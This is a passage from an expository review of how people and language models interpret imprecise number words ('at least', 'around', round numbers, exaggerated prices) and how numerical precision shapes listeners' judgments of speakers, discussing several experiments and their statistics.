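| Overall fit to people's answers (adjusted R²) | | 0.68 | 0.66 |

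The original experimenters excluded participants who scored below 70% on the controls in the first study and below 80% in the other two. The same cutoffs would have excluded GPT-3.5 from two of the studies and Llama-2-70b from one.

An adjusted R² of 0.68 means that the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in people's acceptance rates, but this figure overstates how closely GPT-3.5 matched people. The analysis also took into account which of seven conditions each sentence came from, so some of the fit would remain whatever the model had answered. The data include the control sentences, so a model that could tell plainly true sentences from plainly false ones would track people fairly well without inferring anything about the speaker. The overall fits for the other three models were between 0.18 and 0.42.

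In the central comparison, Llama-2-70b and one of the Mixtral models behaved roughly as people do, rejecting the "or" sentences but not the "possible" ones. GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70b and both Mixtral models also accepted "blue or yellow" more often when one box held a blue ball, while Mistral-Instruct accepted it whether or not one did.

A model could produce this pattern more simply, by marking sentences down for naming a missing color, without considering what Sam or Mia knows. When every ball is yellow, the "or" sentence mentions blue, while the "possible" sentence mentions only yellow, so the model would reject "blue or yellow" and accept "possible". It would also become more lenient once a blue ball appeared. Some people may take the same shortcut, which is close to Aloni's hypothesis. A stricter test would keep the boxes the same and change only what the child can see, much as Goodman and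 Stuhlmüller varied how many letters Laura had opened.

### "At least" and "more than"

A teacher who is asked how many students passed an exam could say "four", "at least four" or "more than three". The last two are true in exactly the same cases, because the number of students is a whole number. But "at least four" more strongly suggests that the teacher hasn't finished marking and doesn't know the final number.

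Cho and Maeng (2025), in *The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference*, use hexagons to illustrate the difference between "more than" and "at least". "A hexagon has more than four sides" is strange to say, but it is true, and the speaker may well know the exact number. "A hexagon has at least five sides" suggests that the speaker doesn't. The situation is the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the words.

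Linguists such as Bart Geurts and Rick Nouwen therefore argue that the speaker's ignorance is part of the meaning of "at least". As Cho and Maeng describe their account, "more than four" means a number larger than four, while "at least five" combines the claims that the number is certainly no smaller than five and that it may be five. Anyone who knows that a hexagon has six sides will reject the second claim about it.

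Other linguists think the implied ignorance comes mainly from the context, and in particular from how precise an answer the listener wants. In an experiment by Alexandre Cremers and colleagues, people judged sentences about eight cards and found "at least" most acceptable when two lay face down, so that nobody could know the exact number. Everyday examples also suggest this. If a coach asks whether there are enough players for a team of five and the captain says, "Yes, at least five", the coach has no reason to think that the captain can't count them, because the coach only asked whether there were enough.

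The two views are closer than they seem. "At least five" amounts to "exactly five or more than five", so a listener can treat it like any other "or" sentence. The speaker could have said "exactly five" or "more than five" but said neither, so presumably doesn't know which is true. "More than four" doesn't single out "exactly five" in this way. This would explain the hexagon example without making the speaker's ignorance part of the meaning of "at least", and would still let the listener drop the inference when the exact number doesn't matter. The two views differ on whether the inference still arises when the speaker plainly knows the number.

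### Judging sentences against pictures

Cho and Maeng tested whether models follow the word or the context. They showed pictures of eight boxes to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024 that can process images. Four of the open boxes contained an object, such as an apple. In half the pictures all eight boxes were open, and in the rest two were closed, so there could have been more than four apples. The models answered "True" or "False" to say whether a sentence was appropriate for the picture. The sentences said that there were "four", "at least four" or "more than three" apples in the boxes. The researchers ran each of the 70 sets of pictures and sentences ten times.

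Their regression estimates imply roughly the following shares of "True" answers for a typical item:

| | GPT-4o, all boxes open | GPT-4o, two closed | Gemini, all boxes open | Gemini, two closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "four" | 94% | 74% | 2% | 2% |
| "at least four" | 98% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| "more than three" | 81% | 85% | 95% | 99% |

The wording clearly made more difference than the closed boxes. Cho and Maeng concluded that the models respond to the modifier but largely fail to use what is visible, and that this supports the view that the modifier itself conveys the speaker's ignorance.

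The results don't support that view very well. "At least four" is true of both kinds of picture, so "True" is a correct answer whether or not the model thinks anybody is ignorant. If ignorance were part of what "at least" meant to these models, they should have answered "False" when all the boxes were open and anyone could see that there were exactly four apples. They almost never did. Cho and Maeng treat the higher share of "True" answers for "at least four" than for "more than three" as a sign of a stronger ignorance inference, but it may only mean that "at least four" is a more natural way to describe four apples.

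Other details in the table are hard to explain as a simple failure to use the pictures. GPT-4o became less willing to accept "four" once two boxes were closed, which is sensible because a closed box might hold a fifth apple. Gemini rejected "four" almost every time, even with four apples in plain view and no closed boxes. It may have miscounted, since a model that saw five apples would reject "four" and accept the other two sentences, as Gemini did.

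The prompt also doesn't mention a speaker, so it is unclear whose ignorance the model was supposed to infer. Cho and Maeng chose true-or-false judgments because earlier experiments found that these detect ignorance better than asking people whether "exactly four" implies "at least four". Later researchers switched to graded scales, however, and Cho and Maeng acknowledge that their two-way format is limiting and that they had no human answers for comparison. A more direct test would have someone in the scenario say "at least four" and then ask whether that person knows the exact number.

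### "Around 20" and "between 10 and 30"

"At least" gives the listener a lower limit, while "around" gives a center and leaves the limits open. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that "around" can be the best choice available even to a speaker who wants to be informative.

A guest might be certain that between 40 and 100 people came to a party, but think that 70 is the most likely number and that there is an 80% chance it was between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" would be safe, but would hide that the guest has a much better idea of the number. "Between 60 and 80" would be false if 85 people came. The guest could give the range and the 80% confidence level, but few people talk that way. "Around 70" is short, doesn't rule out 85, and tells the listener that numbers near 70 are the most likely.

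Égré and colleagues explain how a listener gets this from "around". They suppose that "around n" means "within some margin of n" and that the listener doesn't know the margin. Numbers close to n fall inside almost any margin, while distant ones fall inside only the widest. If x is the true number, k is one of its possible values and y is the margin, the listener's belief after hearing "around n" is:

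P(x = k | around n) ∝ P(x = k) · Σ P(y = i), summing over every margin i that is at least |n − k|

Suppose that somebody says "around 20", that every number was equally likely beforehand, and that the margin on either side of 20 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. All eleven possible margins include 20, six of them (5 to 10) include 25, and only one includes 30. Adding up these counts for every number from 10 to 30 gives 121, so 20 has a probability of 11/121 and 25 has a probability of 6/121. "Between 10 and 30" gives each of the 21 numbers a probability of 1/21.

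| True number | After "around 20" | After "between 10 and 30" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11/121 (9.1%) | 1/21 (4.8%) |
| 22 or 18 (each) | 9/121 (7.4%) | 1/21 (4.8%) |
| 25 or 15 (each) | 6/121 (5.0%) | 1/21 (4.8%) |
| 30 or 10 (each) | 1/121 (0.8%) | 1/21 (4.8%) |

The listener is 75% sure that the number is within five of 20 after hearing "around 20", compared with 52% after hearing "between 10 and 30".

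These numbers depend heavily on the margins the listener considers. Égré and colleagues let the margin for "around 20" run from 0 to 20 in their illustration. Exactly 20 then gets a probability of 1/21, the same as from "between 10 and 30". People probably have a narrower range in mind. When researchers asked people for the widest range compatible with "around" a number, their answers were much narrower than zero to twice the number. Égré and colleagues reply that people may leave out numbers they consider possible but very unlikely.

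Another prediction is that "between" leaves the relative odds of two numbers inside the range unchanged, whereas "around" shifts them towards the number nearer the center. This holds whatever margins the listener has in mind, as long as some of them include one number but not the other. If a listener thought 25 was twice as likely as 20 before hearing "between 10 and 30", it will still be twice as likely afterwards. After "around 20", with equally likely margins from 0 to 10, it will be only 1.09 times as likely. An experimenter could check this in people and in language models even if the two groups started with quite different expectations.

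In this theory, as in RSA, the speaker chooses the words that bring the listener's beliefs closest to the speaker's own. Égré and colleagues give an example in which the number can be anything from 0 to 8. The speaker has ruled out only 0 and 8, but is 96% sure that the answer is 3, 4 or 5. The narrowest range the speaker can be sure of is "between 1 and 7", which gives each number in it a probability of about 14%. "Around 4", if the margin on either side can be anything from 0 to 4, gives 20% to 4 and 16% each to 3 and 5, so the vaguer answer leaves the listener with a more accurate idea of what the speaker thinks.

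"Around" can therefore tell the listener that the speaker is unsure and which numbers the speaker thinks are more likely. But this theory deals with speakers who don't know the exact number. Égré and colleagues point out that a teacher with 29 students may say "around 30" because nobody needs the exact number.

### Why people round numbers that they know

Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, asked strangers in France for the time to estimate how often people round when they have the exact figure in front of them. If nobody rounded, about 20% of answers should be multiples of five minutes, so they estimated the share of people who rounded from how far the share of such answers exceeded 20%.

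A person with an analogue watch may round the time out of laziness, since the dial usually marks only every five minutes. For someone with a digital watch, rounding is extra work. At a science university in Paris, 97% of male students with analogue watches rounded, but 57% of those with digital watches also did, which laziness can't explain.

People may also round out of caution, because they don't trust their watches to the minute. In a shopping center in Lille, an experimenter asked people with analogue watches for the time, either without explanation or while holding up a watch and saying that it was going wrong. When the experimenter simply asked, 94% rounded, compared with 49% when the experimenter needed to set the watch. About half the people were therefore confident enough in their own watches to give the exact minute when it was useful.

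The last experiment gave people a subtler reason to be precise. In the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, the experimenters mentioned that they had an appointment at a particular time. When it was 16 to 30 minutes away, 97% of people rounded. When it was less than 15 minutes away, 75% did, since two minutes matter more to someone who is nearly late. Van der Henst and colleagues concluded that speakers try to be relevant, giving listeners the information they need for as little effort as possible, even if the answer is slightly false. *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* (2008) reports four more experiments on how people tell the time, based on the same idea.

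These results limit what a listener can infer from a rounded answer. Nearly everyone rounds for a passing stranger, so "ten past three" is almost no evidence of whether the speaker knows it is 3:08. If the stranger asked for the exact time to set a watch, the same answer is better evidence that the speaker isn't sure. Whether a listener can reasonably infer ignorance depends on how precise an answer the question required.

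### How listeners interpret a round number

The linguist Manfred Krifka thinks that listeners usually interpret round numbers as approximate. A speaker who wants to convey "somewhere from 39 to 42" could name any of the four numbers, but "forty" is the simplest. An approximate statement is also more likely to be true than an exact one. Listeners can work this out, so they should prefer the approximate interpretation of "forty".

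Mira Ariel argues the opposite, that numbers are harder to use loosely than ordinary words. The meaning of a word such as "nice" can stretch because there is space between it and its neighbors, while "forty" sits between thirty-nine and forty-one. Speakers who want to be approximate therefore say so by adding "about". In one collection of spoken English, Ariel found that speakers marked a set of numbers as approximate about 25% of the time, compared with about 3% for ordinary words such as "nice" and "blue".

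Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, ran four experiments comparing round numbers with sharp ones (non-round numbers such as 38). People accepted that speakers can use round numbers more loosely, but they themselves interpreted round numbers as exact. Katzir and Ariel also cite an earlier experiment by Stephanie Solt and Jon Stevens, in which people interpreted bare numbers as exact about 80% of the time, whether or not the numbers were round.

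That makes it harder to say what a human-like answer from a language model would be. A model that takes "fifty" to mean exactly fifty could be missing a standard inference or doing what most people do. But Katzir and Ariel's experiments concern counted things, and people may interpret round numbers less exactly when they describe measurements or money.

### Exaggerated prices

In the best-known experiment on numbers used loosely, published in 2014, Justine Kao and colleagues had participants read about somebody who had bought an electric kettle, a watch or a laptop. A friend asked whether it was expensive, and the buyer named a price. Participants then judged how likely various actual prices were. When the buyer said that a kettle cost $10,000, people concluded that it cost far less and that the buyer was unhappy with the price.

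The basic RSA model can't explain this, because its speaker never says anything false. Kao and colleagues added speakers who may want to convey the price, a feeling about the price, or both. Suppose, for example, that 999 kettles in 1,000 cost $50 and the other costs $10,000. One buyer in five is annoyed at paying $50, and everybody is annoyed at paying $10,000. Buyers can say either price, and half of them want to convey the price and half how they feel.

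1. Buyers who want to convey the price say what they paid.
2. Annoyed buyers who want to convey their feelings consider what a literal listener would conclude. "$50" would suggest a 20% chance that they are annoyed, and "$10,000" would make it certain. They therefore say "$10,000" five times out of six.
3. Buyers who paid $50 and are content never say "$10,000", because it would convey the wrong feeling.
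4. A listener who hears "$10,000" compares the remaining explanations. Only one kettle in 1,000 really costs that much, whereas one buyer in five is annoyed at paying $50 and might exaggerate.

The exaggeration leaves the listener certain that the buyer is annoyed and 99% sure of the kettle's actual price, $50.

The model handles round numbers in a similar way. Speakers who only want to give a rough price choose "$50" for a kettle that cost $51, because sharp numbers take slightly more effort to say. A listener who knows this interprets "$50" more loosely than "$51". Kao and colleagues found this difference in people's judgments, and their model's predictions correlated strongly with the judgments overall.

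A later variant, *(RSA)²* (2025), has the listener consider which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using. It counts a stated price as an exaggeration if it is more than $10 above the real price, and as rounding if it ends in zero and is $1 away from the real price. Somebody has to define these strategies in advance, whereas in Kao's model exaggeration follows from what the speaker wants to convey.

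### Language models and the $10,000 kettle

Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, repeated Kao's experiment with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave each model the conversation and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the item had a particular price. They averaged ten answers to each question.

The models mostly took the buyer literally. Their answers correlated with people's at 0.53 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37 for Gemini. Only Claude consistently became more likely to infer exaggeration as the stated price rose, and its answers were closest to people's for kettles.

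People slightly favoured the exact interpretation when the price was sharp, such as $51, whereas the models strongly favoured it when the price was round, such as $50. One possible reason is that the models treat round prices as more likely in general. Such a model would readily interpret "$50" as exactly $50, and might treat "$51" as a mistake.

The models also had trouble inferring how the buyer felt. In a separate test, they were given both the real price and the price the buyer stated, and had to judge whether the buyer thought the item was expensive. People see more annoyance in a buyer who exaggerates than in one who states the true price. GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished the two, and Claude tended to rate the truthful buyer as more annoyed. Gemini distinguished them but overestimated annoyance overall.

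Tsvilodub and colleagues then checked whether the models lacked basic knowledge about prices and found that they didn't. The models' expectations about what the items cost correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, and their expectations about which prices buyers would find expensive correlated at 0.78 to 0.97. When the researchers put each model's expectations into Kao's RSA model, the RSA model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at more than 0.9. But the language models' direct answers correlated with these predictions at 0.64 at best. The researchers concluded that the models have the knowledge to interpret the buyer correctly but don't apply it.

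That conclusion seems broadly right, although the researchers tuned two of the RSA calculation's settings for each language model to match the human data. The calculation also supplies all the reasoning about the speaker, so its success shows that the expectations were good enough, but not where the models' own interpretation went wrong.

The researchers next tried to teach the models the missing reasoning by adding a worked example to the prompt. In it, Anne says that a toaster cost $1,000. The example goes through what Anne might want to convey and what toasters usually cost, and concludes that she is exaggerating because she is upset. The researchers also tried shorter examples that covered only Anne's goals or only the usual price. The table gives the correlation between the models' answers and people's answers for each version.

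| Worked example in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Goals and usual price | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Usual price only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The full example helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini a good deal but hardly helped Claude. The example about usual prices worked better than the full one for all three models. Reasoning about the speaker's goals, which is central to Kao's explanation, added little. A model can do fairly well by replacing an absurd price with a normal one, without reasoning about why anybody would say it.

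However, the comparison isn't quite fair. As printed in the supplement, the full example ends by estimating how likely Anne is to think the toaster is expensive, while the price-only example ends by estimating how likely the toaster is to have cost $50. The models then had to answer the second kind of question, so some of the price-only example's advantage may come from showing them the right format.

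All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may interpret prices more like people do. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on everyday reasoning, larger and more recent models matched people's judgments better, though the improvement was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding.

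## How people judge speakers by the precision of their answers

A rounded answer can change what the listener thinks of the speaker, even when it reveals little about what the speaker knows. An employee at a station information desk who says the next train leaves "around ten" will seem bad at the job, but a friend who says the same over dinner will not make a bad impression.

### Why precision is evidence about a person

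A speaker may give an inexact answer out of ignorance, or out of carelessness if they could easily have checked. They may also know the exact figure but give a simpler one out of consideration, or avoid it out of tact because it would be unwelcome. Listeners think a speaker less able if they put the answer down to ignorance or carelessness, but kind if they put it down to consideration or tact. The same words fit all four reasons, so listeners have to judge which is most likely, and the setting is usually the best clue.

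In *Context, precision, and social perception*, Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022) contrast the information desk with a scientist explaining research to a layperson, where the scientist's approximations seem courteous. They add that speakers may also approximate to protect themselves, since "about fifty" is hard to prove wrong.

Speakers seem to weigh several goals when choosing how precise to be. Mühlenbernd and Solt (2022), in *Modeling (im)precision in context*, had people report the time of an event in two situations, and reproduced their answers with a model in which the speaker balances being informative, being accurate and keeping things simple for the hearer. A listener who knows that speakers choose this way can infer something about the speaker from the answer. *Pragmatic alternatives and social meaning* (2025) explicitly links this inference to implicature. "Some" conveys "not all"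 because the speaker could have said "all", and "about fifty" likewise reflects on the speaker because they could have said "forty-nine".

Listeners could also judge speakers without any such reasoning. People who hear "walkin'" instead of "walking" may form an impression of the speaker based on who usually talks that way, although the two words mean the same thing. *The meanings of social meaning* distinguishes such learned associations from judgments that depend on a difference in content, such as the one between "forty-nine" and "about fifty". But number words could also pick up associations if listeners have learned that fussy people say "forty-nine". Changing the setting can help tell the two apart, because a learned association should stay the same in every setting, while a listener who reasons about the speaker should judge the same words differently in court and at a party.

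Most early research compared sharp numbers with round ones in a single setting. According to Beltrama and colleagues' summary, sharp numbers made negotiators' first offers more effective, companies look more competent and products seem more likely to deliver what they promised. But people expected products described with round numbers to last longer. In a 2018 experiment by Beltrama, speakers who used sharp numbers seemed more articulate, intelligent and educated, but also more annoying, pedantic and uptight. Because a round number can be meant exactly or loosely, these studies could not show how people judge a speaker who is openly approximate.

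### "Forty-nine", "fifty" and "about fifty"

Beltrama and colleagues added the missing wording. In their first experiment, a speaker complains that the train to the airport used to take twenty minutes and now takes fifty because of storm damage. The speaker gives the times as sharp numbers ("twenty-one", "forty-nine"), as round numbers, or as round numbers with "around" and "about". The experiment used six such stories about different kinds of quantity, and in each the speaker could plausibly have known the exact figure.

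Each story also came in four settings:

- On the record: the speaker is testifying in court, where accuracy is crucial.
- Persuasion: the speaker wants a town council member to propose a bill.
- Strangers: the speaker is making small talk on a commuter train.
- New colleagues: the speaker is getting to know people at work.

Participants rated the speaker on ten seven-point scales, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups. The status group contained "intelligent", "articulate", "confident" and "trustworthy", and the solidarity group contained "friendly", "likable", "cool" and "laid-back". The third group contained "pedantic" and "uptight". Beltrama and colleagues call it anti-solidarity, but pedantry is a simpler name.

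For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 216 Americans online and excluded 61 who failed a comprehension question. The remaining 155 each rated six speakers. For the second experiment, they recruited 960 people and excluded 150. They turned the airport story into a short cartoon, with the answer in a speech bubble, to try to make the wording and setting more noticeable. Each participant saw only one version.

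| Average rating (1 to 7) | "Forty-nine" | "Fifty" | "About fifty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, first experiment | 5.01 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Status, second experiment | 5.16 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| Solidarity, first experiment | 4.37 | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| Solidarity, second experiment | 4.15 | 4.60 | 4.84 |
| Pedantry, first experiment | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.10 |
| Pedantry, second experiment | 3.85 | 3.59 | 3.49 |

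In both experiments, speakers who gave precise numbers scored significantly higher on status and pedantry than speakers who said "about", and significantly lower on solidarity. The differences in status (how capable a speaker seemed) and solidarity (how pleasant a speaker seemed) were small.

Most of these differences are small. In the first experiment, the gap in status is 0.17 points, while individual ratings typically differed from the average by about one point. If you picked one rating of a "forty-nine" speaker and one of an "about fifty" speaker at random, the first would be higher only about 55% of the time.

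The solidarity gap in the second experiment looks much larger, at 0.69 points, but one of the averages behind it is probably a misprint. Beltrama and colleagues describe the gap between sharp and round numbers as especially large among strangers, where it was 0.44, but the printed averages give a gap just as large, 0.45, for all four settings together. Their significance test also fits a gap of about 0.2 much better, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

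### How much the setting mattered

If listeners reason about why a speaker is being vague, saying "about fifty" should lower a witness's status more than a new colleague's. The first experiment found this pattern. In court, speakers who gave precise numbers averaged 5.13 for status and those who said "about" averaged 4.74, while among new colleagues the averages were 4.93 and 4.95. Round numbers also seemed more pedantic than approximate ones among new colleagues (4.37 against 3.98), but not in court (4.20 against 4.21).

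Neither result recurred in the second experiment, although Beltrama and colleagues had designed it to make the setting more prominent. Instead, participants rated speakers who gave sharp numbers higher in status than those who gave round ones in the persuasion setting (5.23 against 4.98) but not in court, and the solidarity gap among strangers disappeared in court.

Chance could produce a pattern like this. Three wordings make three pairs and four settings make six, so the setting could alter a difference between wordings in eighteen ways. With three groups of traits, that makes 54 possible effects per experiment. At the usual significance threshold, two or three of them should appear even if the setting makes no difference. Beltrama and colleagues found two in each experiment, and not the same two. This estimate is rough because the comparisons overlap, and most of the effects they found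 went in the predicted direction. Still, these experiments are much better evidence that precision has a general effect than that its effect depends on the setting.

One result for round numbers does suggest reasoning. Beltrama and colleagues propose testing situations that demand so much accuracy that listeners take even "fifty" as exact. If "forty-nine" still makes a different impression there, listeners must have attached that impression to sharp numbers themselves. The court in their second experiment comes close to this, and the two wordings scored nearly the same there, at 4.90 and 4.84 for status and 3.88 and 3.89 for solidarity. But with roughly seventy people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

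### Does precision help, or does vagueness hurt?

In both experiments, people gave speakers who used round numbers about as much status as those who used sharp ones, but found them no more pedantic than those who used approximate ones. One interpretation is that a bare round number, such as "fifty minutes", is neutral. If so, "about" lowers a speaker's status, while a sharp number like "forty-nine" does little to raise it and makes the speaker seem pedantic.

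The other interpretation is that round numbers themselves affect how listeners judge the speaker, and that the effect depends on whether listeners take the numbers as exact. A listener who takes "fifty" as exact gives the speaker credit for precision, and one who takes it as approximate does not find the speaker fussy. The status ratings are hard to reconcile with Krifka's view, which Beltrama and colleagues cite, that listeners normally take round numbers as approximate. The ratings fit better with Katzir and Ariel's experiments, in which people took round numbers as exact.

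Beltrama and colleagues suggest testing the idea that round numbers are neutral by using speech in which the number is unintelligible. Kathryn Campbell-Kibler did something similar for "-in'" and "-ing" by covering the ending with noise. If listeners gave speakers whose number was unintelligible the same mixed ratings as speakers who said "fifty", that would support the idea.

### The insurance agent and the friend

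Stephanie Solt, Roland Mühlenbernd and Mariya Burbelko tested the effect of the setting more cleanly in *Social meaning and pragmatic reasoning* (2025). Mühlenbernd describes their experiment, which was later used as a benchmark for language models, in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026). In one of its six dialogues, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen. Either an insurance agent about to start the paperwork or a friend vaguely thinking of buying a bicycle asks what it cost. Jamie answers either "The bicycle cost $500" or "The bicycle cost about $500."

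The researchers randomly assigned 371 participants to a dialogue and to one of four conditions, which combined two wordings with two listeners, with about 93 people per condition. They had checked beforehand that people thought one version of each dialogue called for more precision than the other. Beltrama and colleagues had instead relied on their own sense of how much precision a courtroom or a party requires.

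Participants rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on six traits. Ten effects were significant. Five were effects of wording, where the precise speaker scored higher across the two situations combined. The other five were interactions, where the precise speaker's advantage was larger when precision mattered.

| Trait | Precise speaker rated higher overall | Advantage larger when precision mattered |
|---|---|---|
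| Competent | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledgeable | Yes | Yes |
| Well-prepared | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful | Yes | Yes |
| Likeable | No | Yes |
| Pedantic | Yes | No |

Nine of these effects were significant at the 0.001 level, and the tenth, the interaction for "knowledgeable", was significant only at the 0.05 level. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, though it could explain the scattered interactions in the earlier study.

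A fixed association with "about" could explain the left-hand column of the table, but it accounts less easily for the interactions. The same words, "about $500", hurt people's impression of Jamie more with the insurance agent than with the friend. To explain this by association, we would have to assume that people have learned a separate impression of "about" for each kind of situation.

The likeability result supports the same conclusion. Precision had no overall effect on likeability, but its effect depended on who was asking. Beltrama and colleagues averaged over four settings and found that approximate speakers came across as more pleasant. The two studies agree if being approximate is pleasant only when the listener doesn't need the detail. The insurance agent needs it, so a helpful speaker gives the agent a figure to write down.

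The comparison also differs from the earlier one because "$500" is a round number, so the precise wording in the bicycle dialogue corresponds to Beltrama and colleagues' "fifty", not their "forty-nine". This makes it less surprising that precision didn't make Jamie less likeable overall, but more surprising that precise speakers seemed more pedantic, since the earlier experiments found no overall difference in pedantry between "fifty" and "about fifty".

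### The Social Evaluation Model

In a March 2026 talk, *Do Large Language Models Approximate Social Meaning?*, Mühlenbernd proposed the Social Evaluation Model to explain results like these. According to this model, listeners use the speaker's wording and the situation to infer what the speaker knows and is trying to do, then base their judgments of competence and likability on those inferences.

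An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce both kinds of effect. Suppose that 80% of people know what their bicycle cost, and that the rest always say "about $500". People who know the price say "about" to an insurance agent perhaps 5% of the time, because the agent needs an exact figure. They say it to a friend half the time, because precision makes no difference there. The listener knows all this and works out how likely Jamie is to know the price.

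| | Insurance agent | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Share of informed speakers who say "about $500" | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that Jamie knows the price, after "$500" | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that Jamie knows the price, after "about $500" | 17% | 67% |

With the agent, 20% of all speakers say "about" because they don't know, and 4% (5% of the 80% who know) say it although they do, so the chance that Jamie knows is 4 in 24. With the friend, the chance is 40 in 60. The speaker who says "$500" therefore looks better informed in both situations, which is the effect of wording. The gap is 83 percentage points with the agent and 33 with the friend, and this difference is the interaction.

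Listeners judge motives in a similar way. Two-thirds of the people who say "about $500" to a friend know the exact price and have chosen the easier answer, which the friend may take as relaxed or considerate. Few of the people who say it to an agent know the exact price, and those who do are making the agent's job harder, so the agent has no reason to like them for it.

The model also explains why the status gaps in Beltrama and colleagues' first experiment were small. The researchers wrote the stories so that the speaker would plausibly know the exact figure. If listeners are already confident that the speaker knows it, "about" shouldn't lower their opinion of the speaker much.

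Judgments of pedantry fit less well with the idea that listeners consider a speaker's motives. If they did, a speaker who is needlessly exact with a friend should seem more pedantic than one who is exact with an insurance agent, but no such interaction appears among the ten effects. A missing effect is weak evidence, especially for a number as round as $500, but an association between exact answers and fussy people would produce this pattern. Listeners may well reason about motives when they judge competence but rely on habit when they judge pedantry.

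A direct test would be to tell participants that Jamie has the receipt. If the low knowledge ratings after "about $500" come from doubts about what Jamie knows, those low ratings should mostly disappear. Competence ratings might still be lower, because saying "about" to an insurer while holding the receipt looks careless.

### Speakers who can't answer and speakers who won't

The model should also apply to answers that don't involve numbers. In *Pragmatic violations affect social inferences about the speaker* (2023), Andrea Beltrama and Anna Papafragou examined two other ways of breaking Grice's maxims. Speakers seemed less competent and less warm when they gave too little information, for example by answering "in the morning" when somebody needed to know the time of a meeting, or when they said something irrelevant. Mühlenbernd cites the study as evidence that listeners infer a speaker's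 motives from the answer and judge the speaker by those motives.

Beltrama and Papafragou also varied why speakers gave bad answers. Irrelevant answers reduced speakers' perceived warmth less when they were unable to give a better answer than when they were unwilling. The Social Evaluation Model predicts this, because the speaker breaks the same maxim in both cases and only the inferred motive differs.

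However, ratings of competence did not differ between speakers who couldn't answer and speakers who could but wouldn't. This is somewhat of a problem for the model, because if competence depends on what listeners think a speaker knows, the speakers who couldn't answer should have seemed less competent. Perhaps participants thought that a competent person would at least admit to not knowing. That is reasonable, but it means that judgments of competence depend on how people handle not knowing as well as on whether they know. The comparison was also between groups of people in two separate experiments, which is weaker than varying the speaker's reason for not answering within one experiment.

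The model is also incomplete for speakers who may not be cooperative. A seller who asks for $4,985 may have calculated the price carefully, or may have chosen an odd figure because it sounds calculated. A suspicious listener should give less credit for precision than one who trusts the seller. In the persuasion setting of Beltrama and colleagues' second experiment, the speaker wanted something from the listener, and precise answers earned more status than round ones but no more than approximate ones. Beltrama and colleagues have no full explanation and suggest that building rapport with a council member may matter more than precision. The result is only a hint about the role of suspicion, because the experiment didn't vary whether the listener had reason to distrust the speaker.

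Vagueness can also look like a tactic. *Give Me a Straight Answer* (Wang and Ziano, 2023) reports nine experiments and finds that people like speakers less when their answers are ambiguous. In one of its examples, somebody denies a sexual relationship by saying that there "is" none, hoping the listener will conclude there never was one. This is compatible with the finding that approximate speakers seem more pleasant, because the listener can infer a different motive in each case. "About fifty minutes" usually spares the listener a detail that doesn't matter, whereas an ambiguous denial hides what the listener wants to know. An inexact number could arouse the same suspicion, for example if a company reported "around a hundred" injuries at its factory.

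### When the speaker's character changes the number

What listeners already think of a speaker also affects how precisely they interpret the speaker's numbers. If a phone costs $193 and someone says, "The price is $200," listeners may accept this as rounding from one person and treat it as a mistake from another.

In *Social identity affects imprecision resolution across different tasks* (2024), Andrea Beltrama and Florian Schwarz tested whether a speaker's personality affects how exactly people interpret what they say. They described "nerdy" speakers as studious, introverted and uptight, and "chill" speakers as extroverted, sociable and laid-back. In the first experiment, participants chose the picture that matched what the speaker had said, and they interpreted numbers more exactly when the speaker was nerdy. In the second, participants judged whether statements were true, and they accepted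 inexact statements more readily from chill speakers.

In 2021, Beltrama presented a version of the picture task with 188 people recruited online and 133 students. Participants hear a number and choose between a screen that shows a slightly different number and a covered screen. Those who take the number loosely can choose the visible screen, while those who take it exactly have to conclude that the speaker means the covered one. The task is useful because participants judge only which screen the speaker means, not whether the speaker is right.

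*From social identity to meaning interpretation: when looser speakers are treated more strictly* (Beltrama and Schwarz, 2022) reported the opposite of the 2024 result on tolerance.

Two plausible habits of listeners would have these opposite effects. A listener who expects a chill speaker to talk loosely will take "$200" to mean roughly $200, and so will count the statement as true when the actual price is $193. But a listener may also consider whether the speaker knows the price. From a nerdy speaker, "$200" looks like deliberate rounding by someone who has seen the price tag, while from a chill speaker it may look like a guess that happened to be close. The listener then judges the nerdy speaker more favorably than the chill one.

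The type of question can't be the whole explanation for why listeners are sometimes tolerant of chill speakers and sometimes strict with them. If it were, people would be tolerant when asked what a speaker means and strict when asked whether the speaker is right, but the 2024 experiments found more tolerance for chill speakers even when participants judged truth. How much the participants believed the speaker knew may matter more. An experiment could test this by showing both speakers reading the price tag. If doubts about knowledge make listeners strict with chill speakers, the strictness should then disappear, leaving only the expectation of loose talk.

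Studies fairly consistently find that listeners take a nerdy speaker's numbers more exactly, but the evidence on whose inexact statements they forgive is mixed. Listeners' impressions of a speaker and their interpretations of the speaker's numbers can also reinforce each other. A precise number makes a speaker seem uptight, and listeners then take that speaker's next number more exactly, even if it is a round one meant loosely.

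## Whether models judge speakers by precision as people do

Mühlenbernd gave three language models the dialogue about Jamie's stolen bicycle and the five others from the same experiment, and asked them to make the same ratings that people had made. Most tests of models as listeners mark each answer right or wrong. Here the human ratings also show roughly how much a word such as "about" should change a listener's opinion, so a model can prefer the right speaker but do so far too strongly.

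### The same speakers on the same scales

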